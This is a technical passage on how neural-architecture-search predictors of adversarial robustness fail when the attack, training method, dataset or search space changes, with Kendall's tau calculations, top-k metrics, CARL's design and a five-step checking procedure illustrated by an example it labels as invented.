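| Unfamiliar search space | Inferred | Measured |
| Errors among the best networks | Measured, with supernet scores | Measured |
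| Accidental correlations | Inferred | Measured |
| Faulty labels | Measured | – |

Most of the measurements on robust accuracy compare two sets of measured accuracies and involve no predictor. They show how well a predictor would do under new conditions if it reproduced its training labels perfectly, but a real predictor adds its own errors.

### A different attack

Wu and colleagues report a Spearman coefficient of 0.487 between FGSM and PGD accuracy at 8/255 after ordinary training. If the two accuracies follow a joint normal distribution, this corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.34, so a perfect predictor of FGSM accuracy would order only 67% of pairs correctly under PGD. After adversarial training, it would order about 98% correctly.

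Some of the disagreement after ordinary training comes from noise in near-zero PGD accuracies. But the problem also exists at 1/255, where searching on FGSM accuracy found an architecture whose PGD accuracy was 11 points below the best.

Adversarial training makes the choice of attack less important, but some differences remain. Feng and colleagues list the accuracies of nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks under several attacks at the usual budget. These are four of them, in per cent:

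| Network | FGSM | 20-step PGD | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACL | 59.29 | 52.18 | 51.72 | 48.59 |
| PDARTS | 59.12 | 51.32 | 50.91 | 48.52 |
| DSRNA | 54.49 | 49.11 | 48.89 | 44.87 |
| ResNet-18 | 54.64 | 45.86 | 45.53 | 43.22 |

Twenty-step PGD ranks the nine networks in the same order as AutoAttack. FGSM orders 3 of the 36 pairs differently from AutoAttack, for a Kendall's tau of 0.83. The choice of attack changes the gaps between networks more than their order. RACL leads PDARTS by 0.81 points under 100-step PGD but by only 0.07 under AutoAttack. DSRNA's accuracy falls 4.0 points from 100-step PGD to AutoAttack, while the other networks lose 2.3 to 3.1.

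Attacks can also differ in how they measure perturbations. Some limit the ℓ2 distance, which is the square root of the summed squared changes, instead of the largest change to any pixel. Ning and colleagues scored 200 architectures in their 24-channel supernet by the typical size of the smallest perturbation that changed the answer. The rankings from DeepFool and the basic iterative method had a tau of 0.724 when both attacks measured the largest pixel change. When the basic iterative method used the ℓ2 distance instead, tau fell to 0.644.

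Anyone who has kept the weights of the test networks can check for this failure by attacking the networks again with twenty-step PGD, which takes less than two hours for 100 NAS-Bench-201 networks at the rate estimated earlier. If the predictions have a much lower tau with the new accuracies than with the old ones, the remedy is to relabel the training networks with the new attack and refit the predictor.

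### A different training method

Under the same normal approximation, a perfect predictor of PGD accuracy at 8/255 after ordinary training would correctly order only about 63% of pairs of architectures after adversarial training. Ranking by FGSM accuracy after ordinary training would correctly order about 89%. How much worse a predictor ranks architectures when the training method changes therefore depends heavily on the labels it was trained on.

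Wu and colleagues found that the top architectures in the two collections also differ notably. In the ten best adversarially trained networks, the 3×3 convolution is the most common operation on most edges of the cell, and a skip connection is the most common on one.

Checking for this failure means training networks with the new method, but a small random sample is enough to detect a serious problem. For $n$ networks, tau between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of

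$$\sqrt{\frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}}.$$

For 30 networks, Kendall's tau has a standard deviation of 0.13 when the predicted and measured rankings are unrelated. A predictor with a tau of 0.7 on its old labels and 0.2 on the new ones has clearly failed, while a fall from 0.7 to 0.6 could be chance. Training and attacking 30 networks takes about 55 GPU hours at Wu and colleagues' rate. A predictor that fails needs labels from the new training method, but the old labels can still be useful for pretraining its encoder.

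### A different image dataset

Ning and colleagues searched for robust networks on CIFAR-10, then adversarially trained them on other datasets, including SVHN, which contains photographed house-number digits. The table gives the percentage accuracy under 100-step PGD. RobNet-free is another member of the RobNet family.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSRobNet-2000 | 53.2 | 31.5 | 55.1 |
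| MSRobNet-1560 | 53.1 | 31.5 | 54.2 |
| RobNet-free | 52.6 | 30.8 | 56.9 |
| MSRobNet-1000 | 52.3 | 31.1 | 58.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 51.5 | 29.7 | 48.8 |
| VGG-16 | 47.9 | 25.8 | 45.1 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 47.8 | 26.2 | 53.9 |

MSRobNet-1560 beats RobNet-free by half a point on CIFAR-10, but on SVHN it loses to RobNet-free by 2.7 points and to the smaller MSRobNet-1000 by 4.4. Across all seven networks, the tau between the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 rankings is 0.76, but between the CIFAR-10 and SVHN rankings it is only 0.33. Ning and colleagues suggest that architectures transfer less well to datasets that differ more from the original.

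Seven networks are a small sample, and the SVHN results have no standard deviations. But the MSRobNets varied by only 0.3 to 0.5 points between runs on CIFAR-10, so chance is unlikely to explain a reversal of several points. The table also doesn't test a predictor directly, since MSRobNet-1560 came from the evolutionary search that didn't use one. A predictor that had learned the CIFAR-10 ranking would still misrank these networks on SVHN.

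Casarin, Lanz and Escalera (2024), in *GRASP-GCN*, directly tested whether predictions of clean accuracy transfer between datasets. They trained 2,000 architectures on each of four datasets, fitted a graph network to the accuracies from one dataset, and tested it on the others without refitting. They measured precision as the share of the predicted top ten architectures that are truly good. A predictor fitted to CIFAR-10 accuracies had a precision of 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and 0.60 on CIFAR-100.

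A predictor trained on CIFAR-100 itself reached only 0.65 there, so most of the drop occurs because the best CIFAR-100 networks are harder to pick out. Only 0.05 of it comes from using the wrong dataset's labels. A fair test of transfer, including one on robust accuracy, needs a predictor trained on the target dataset for comparison.

How well a predictor transfers between two datasets also depends on which one it was trained on. A predictor trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing that nearly all of the architectures classify well, had a precision of 0.36 on CIFAR-100. One trained on CIFAR-100 had a precision of 0.94 on Fashion-MNIST. If a project can't get labels on its own dataset, labels from a harder dataset are probably a better substitute than labels from an easier one. This may not hold for accuracy under attack after ordinary training, because the rankings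 on different datasets are then nearly unrelated.

### Larger or unfamiliar search spaces

The MSRobNet team's first predictor failed in the space of $2.7\times10^{67}$ architectures. This is unsurprising, because an architecture in this space has eight independent cells with 28 yes-or-no choices each, 224 in total, and the team had only 200 scored architectures to train the predictor on. Even a linear formula with one weight per choice would have more unknowns than data points.

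The team instead used a smaller space of 112 choices, which is small enough for the predictor to guide a search but may leave out the best designs. Other options are to collect more labels or use an encoder with more built-in information about networks.

Predictors can also become less accurate in a moderately sized search space when its networks vary widely. On a sample of NAS-Bench-101 networks, Kadlecová and colleagues found that two established predictors, BANANAS and a graph convolution network, predicted clean accuracy much worse than they had in an earlier survey. They suggest that the sample was so diverse that most test networks were unlike any in the training set. They didn't test this explanation, but an earlier study found that one encoding had a similar weakness when the test networks came from outside the region used for training.

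Hand-computed features have a different problem. GRAF defines each feature by a subset of the available operations, so a forest trained on NAS-Bench-201 has no feature for a 5×5 convolution and can't account for one in a new cell. The features that matter also differ between search spaces. In Kadlecová and colleagues' analysis of forests for clean accuracy, the jacov proxy was the most important input on NAS-Bench-201 but was not among the top ten on NAS-Bench-101 or NAS-Bench-301. The numbers of edges at each node mattered on those two benchmarks but not on NAS-Bench-201, although all three sets of labels came from CIFAR-10. The team doubts that transfer between search spaces is a well-posed problem, because each benchmark trains its networks differently.

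Predictors trained on one search space still do better than guessing on another. Ji and colleagues tested CDP, a predictor trained on NAS-Bench-101 and NAS-Bench-201, on a reduced version of the DARTS space. Its tau for clean accuracy was 0.53, which means it put about 77% of pairs in the right order. Adding their method, CARL, raised tau to 0.57.

A random split of the labelled networks can't detect this kind of failure, because the training and test networks then come from the same population. It is better to hold out an entire region. On NAS-Bench-201, one could train only on cells with at most four convolutions and test on those with five or six. There are

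$$\binom{6}{5}\cdot 2^5\cdot 3+2^6=640$$

fillings of the second kind, before merging duplicates. The region is also a useful one to test, since the best adversarially trained cells use many 3×3 convolutions. A tau that is high on a random test set and low in the held-out region means that the predictor can't be trusted far from its labels.

### Errors among the best networks

Kendall's tau can be very high even when the predictor's first choice is terrible. Suppose that a predictor ranks $n$ networks perfectly, except that it puts the worst one first. Only the $n-1$ pairs that include this network are wrong, so

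$$\tau = 1-\frac{2(n-1)}{n(n-1)/2}=1-\frac{4}{n}.$$

With 100 networks, tau is 0.96, and someone who trains only the first choice gets the worst network of all.

Tau can also be higher for the less useful of two rankings. *Training-free Neural Architecture Search through Variance of Knowledge of Deep Network Weights* (2025) compares two artificial examples. The first ranking swaps the best two networks with the third and fourth. The second ranks the top networks correctly but reverses the order of the worst four. The first has four pairs in the wrong order and the second has six, so with ten networks tau is 0.82 for the first and 0.73 for the second.

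That paper recommends a measure from research on search engines, the normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG. Each network receives a relevance score, and mistakes count more near the top of the list. In the version that Casarin and colleagues use, the gain of the first $k$ networks is

$$\mathrm{DCG}_k=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{2^{\mathrm{rel}_i}-1}{\log_2(i+1)},$$

where $\mathrm{rel}_i$ is the relevance of the network in place $i$. Dividing by the gain of a perfect ranking gives nDCG. If the best four networks have relevance 4, 3, 2 and 1 and the rest have 0, the ranking with the perfect top scores 1 and the one with the damaged top scores 14.1/21.3 = 0.66.

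Real predictors show the same gap between the overall ranking and the top. *RiPPLE* (2026) predicts clean accuracy from the early part of training, so it sees much more than the graph. On NAS-Bench-201 it still has trouble with the best networks:

| Dataset | Spearman | Precision, top 10 | Overlap, top 1% | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.969 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.08 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.968 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.56 points |
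| Small ImageNet | 0.968 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 1.49 points |

The last column is the regret, the true accuracy of the best network minus that of the network the predictor ranks first. On CIFAR-10, only three of the predicted top ten are in the true top ten, but the network ranked first is within a tenth of a point of the best. The best networks are nearly equal in accuracy, so misranking them loses little. On the small ImageNet images, the overall correlation is similar, but the regret is 1.5 points.

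The closest evidence for robust accuracy comes from the MSRobNet supernets. With 30 initial channels, scores for 200 architectures under FGSM and under seven-step PGD had a tau of 0.859, but only six of the top ten under one attack were also in the top ten under the other. Two random top tens would share 0.5 architectures on average, so the overlap is still useful, but it is well below what one might expect from a tau of 0.859.

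Such errors do little harm after adversarial training, where even a local search guided by clean accuracy finds an architecture within half a percentage point of the best PGD accuracy. After ordinary training, a wrong first choice could do much more harm.

A predictor with a lower tau can still produce a good shortlist. In *From Regression to Inference*, a predictor called ConvNP has a lower tau than CARL but consistently identifies high-performing networks, as measured by the share of those networks that appear among its first $k$ choices.

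The simplest remedy is to train and attack a shortlist of networks instead of one, then refit the predictor on the results before choosing again. Each NAS-Bench-201 architecture has 24 neighbours that differ from it in one operation. Training and attacking some neighbours of the best design tests whether the predictor can distinguish nearly identical networks, a task that zero-cost proxies do badly.

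### Accidental correlations in small samples

With few labels, some features will be common in good networks by chance. In a random sample of $n$ networks, the correlation between accuracy and an irrelevant feature has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, or 0.18 for 32 networks. One-hot encoding gives a NAS-Bench-201 cell 30 features. If all 30 were irrelevant and independent, the largest correlation would typically be about 0.4 with 32 networks, 0.2 with 128 and 0.07 with 1,024. A predictor can't separate accidental correlations from real ones using the labels alone.

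CARL, the encoder that separates critical from redundant features, aims to stop predictors from using such correlations as shortcuts. Ji and colleagues considered building new architectures from the critical part of one and the redundant part of another. However, the parts might not fit together into a working network, and nobody knows in advance which features are critical. CARL therefore recombines them inside the encoder:

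1. A graph convolution network computes an embedding for each node and edge.
2. A small network gives each node and edge two weights that add up to 1, one for the critical part and one for the redundant part.
3. Two further graph networks turn the parts into separate embeddings.
4. During training, the method pairs each critical embedding with a redundant embedding from a random other architecture.

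The training loss has three terms:

$$L=L_C+\lambda_1L_R+\lambda_2L_I.$$

$L_C$ is a hinge loss that requires the critical embeddings alone to rank the networks correctly. $L_R$ pushes the prediction from every redundant embedding towards the mean accuracy, so that these embeddings carry no information about performance. $L_I$ requires the recombined embeddings to be ranked in the same order as the networks that supplied their critical parts. Both λ values are 0.5.

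If accidental correlations are the problem, CARL should help most when there are the fewest labels. The table compares CARL's tau for clean accuracy on NAS-Bench-201 with that of PINAT, a transformer.

| Labels | CARL | PINAT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | 0.656 | 0.549 | 0.107 |
| 156 | 0.697 | 0.631 | 0.066 |
| 469 | 0.755 | 0.706 | 0.049 |
| 781 | 0.794 | 0.761 | 0.033 |
| 1,563 | 0.805 | 0.784 | 0.021 |

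CARL's lead shrinks steadily as the number of labels grows, as expected from the argument. On NAS-Bench-101 it is gone once the predictors have labels for 1% of the networks, where CARL scores 0.844 and PINAT 0.846. This only weakly supports the causal explanation, because any encoder that needs fewer labels would show the same pattern. The lead of GATES over simpler encoders, for example, shrinks in the same way.

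The tests in which Ji and colleagues removed parts of their method are more informative. With 156 labels, tau was 0.638 without the second and third terms of the loss, 0.645 or 0.654 with one of them, and 0.697 with both. Pairing in a fixed order instead of at random lowered tau to 0.652. The recombination therefore seems to help only when the redundant parts vary, which fits the explanation.

The team also checked whether CARL's critical features matter. In one network with 94.36% clean accuracy, they masked the cell's edges one at a time. Performance dropped most for the three edges that CARL had marked as important. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single network.

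None of these tests involved an attack. Ji and colleagues note that CARL is designed for one objective at a time, and that different objectives may depend on different critical features. A feature that is redundant for clean accuracy could therefore be critical for PGD accuracy. To predict robust accuracy, CARL would need robust-accuracy labels and separate tests.

Fitting the predictor to several random samples of the same size reveals accidental correlations. If the top twenty designs or the most important features change completely from one sample to the next, the predictor is relying on chance. The most reliable remedy is to label more designs. A researcher who suspects one feature can also choose which designs to label, by changing only that feature in several good designs and measuring both versions of each.

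### Labels that overstate robustness

An attack that fails to find an existing adversarial example makes the network look more robust than it is. The label for architecture $a$ is then

$$y(a)=r(a)+b(a),$$

where $r(a)$ is the accuracy under the worst permitted perturbations and $b(a)$ is the share of images on which the attack missed a successful one. If $b$ is the same for every network, the labels are too high but the ranking is correct. The ranking suffers when $b$ varies with the architecture.

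Ning and colleagues' results contain examples of both. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 64×64-pixel photographs, they attacked four adversarially trained networks at 4/255. The networks' accuracies were 28.8% to 30.6% under five-step PGD and 24.4% to 26.5% under twenty-step PGD. The shorter attack overstated each network's accuracy by about four points, but the order of the four stayed the same.

On SVHN, the one-step FGSM attack overestimated robustness by different amounts for different networks. ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 73.5% under FGSM to 48.8% under 100-step PGD, while MobileNet-V2's fell from 73.0% to 53.9%. A predictor trained on the FGSM labels would learn that the two networks are about equally robust, with ResNet-18 slightly ahead, even though MobileNet-V2 is five points more accurate under PGD.

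Misleading gradients cause errors that longer attacks of the same kind may not fix. The supernet trained on FGSM images is the most extreme case in this literature. The one-point overestimate for a NAS-Bench-201 cell with four deleted edges is much smaller, but it still matters because the number of deleted edges is visible in the graph. If $b(a)$ depends on structure, the predictor can learn it as easily as $r(a)$.

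A held-out test set doesn't detect this problem if its labels come from the same attack. The predictor then gets credit for reproducing the error, and tau may be excellent. Other signs do reveal it:

- An attack without gradients, such as Square, finds more adversarial examples than PGD does.
- One large step does more damage than several small ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, FGSM lowered accuracy further than five-step PGD for all four networks, which shows that five steps were too few.
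- Accuracy keeps falling as the attack gets more steps or random restarts.
- Accuracy stays well above zero at a budget large enough to destroy the image.

The remedy is to test the labelled networks again with a longer attack and with one that doesn't use gradients, and to count an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under both. If a pilot on a few dozen networks shows that this changes each network's measured accuracy by about the same amount, the original labels are good enough for ranking.

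### A checking procedure

These checks catch most of the failures above. The first four use networks that already have labels or weights, and only the last requires new training.

**1. Comparison with simple baselines.** The predictor should beat both parameter count and a predictor trained only on clean accuracy, using the same test networks. Kadlecová and colleagues also propose GRAF as a baseline for more complex predictors. Xu and colleagues found a tau of only 0.889 between validation and test accuracy in NAS-Bench-201, so gains above that value aren't meaningful for a predictor trained on validation accuracy and evaluated on test accuracy. Repeated training runs of the same architectures would provide a similar limit for robust accuracy.

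**2. The test can hold out a whole region of the search space.** The region should contain designs that the search is likely to choose, such as cells with many convolutions. The predictor's score on this region is a better guide to its performance in a search than its score on a random sample.

**3. Metrics for the top of the ranking** An evaluation should report precision among the top K, the best true rank among the top K, and the regret of the first choice alongside tau. It is best to set K in advance to the number of networks the project can train.

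**4. The check should include a second attack** that works differently from the one that produced the labels. Square is a good choice if the labels came from PGD. Testing at several perturbation budgets is better than testing at one. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), for example, tests at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

**5. The project should train the chosen designs and measure them with AutoAttack**, using the training method, dataset and network size of the intended use. It should also train a few designs chosen by the best baseline, to check whether the predictor led to a better network than a simple measure such as parameter count would have. Training ten designs three times each takes about 55 GPU hours at the NAS-RobBench-201 rate, not including AutoAttack.

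AutoAttack suits the final check because it leaves few decisions to the person running it. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) explains that AutoAttack has fixed settings, checks automatically for convergence, and combines four different attacks. The evaluation in that paper uses 1,024 images, which gives a standard error of 1.6 points for an accuracy near 50%. The full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images reduces this to 0.5 points, so it is better for comparing similar networks.

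AutoAttack is less helpful for networks with ordinary training unless the budget is small. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), it pushed nearly every model without adversarial training below 10% accuracy, which is too low to tell good designs from bad ones.

The following example, **with invented numbers**, shows why the later checks matter. A predictor trained on PGD labels ranks ten test networks, and the researcher then measures their accuracy under three attacks.

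| Network | Predicted | PGD | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 51% | 48% | 37% | 35% |
| A | 49% | 50% | 54% | 47% |
| B | 48% | 49% | 53% | 46% |
| C | 47% | 47% | 51% | 44% |
| D | 45% | 46% | 50% | 43% |
| E | 44% | 44% | 48% | 41% |
| F | 42% | 43% | 47% | 40% |
| G | 41% | 41% | 45% | 38% |
| H | 39% | 39% | 43% | 36% |
| I | 37% | 37% | 41% | 34% |

Against the PGD labels, the predictor gets only two of the 45 pairs wrong, by placing J above A and B, so tau is (43 − 2)/45 = 0.91. The predicted top three are also the top three under PGD, and the first choice, J, is only two points less accurate under PGD than the best network.

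The Square attack is weaker than PGD on every other network but lowers J's accuracy from 48% to 37%, so J's gradients are probably misleading. Under AutoAttack, J has 35% accuracy and ranks ninth of ten, 12 points behind A. The predicted ranking now has eight of the 45 pairs in the wrong order, and tau falls to (37 − 8)/45 = 0.64.

A researcher who trains only the predictor's first choice ends up with J, while one who trains its top three and tests them with AutoAttack finds A. The predictor still needs correcting, because it probably learned to overestimate J's adversarial accuracy from similar networks in its training set. Running Square Attack on those networks would show which labels to replace before the next search.
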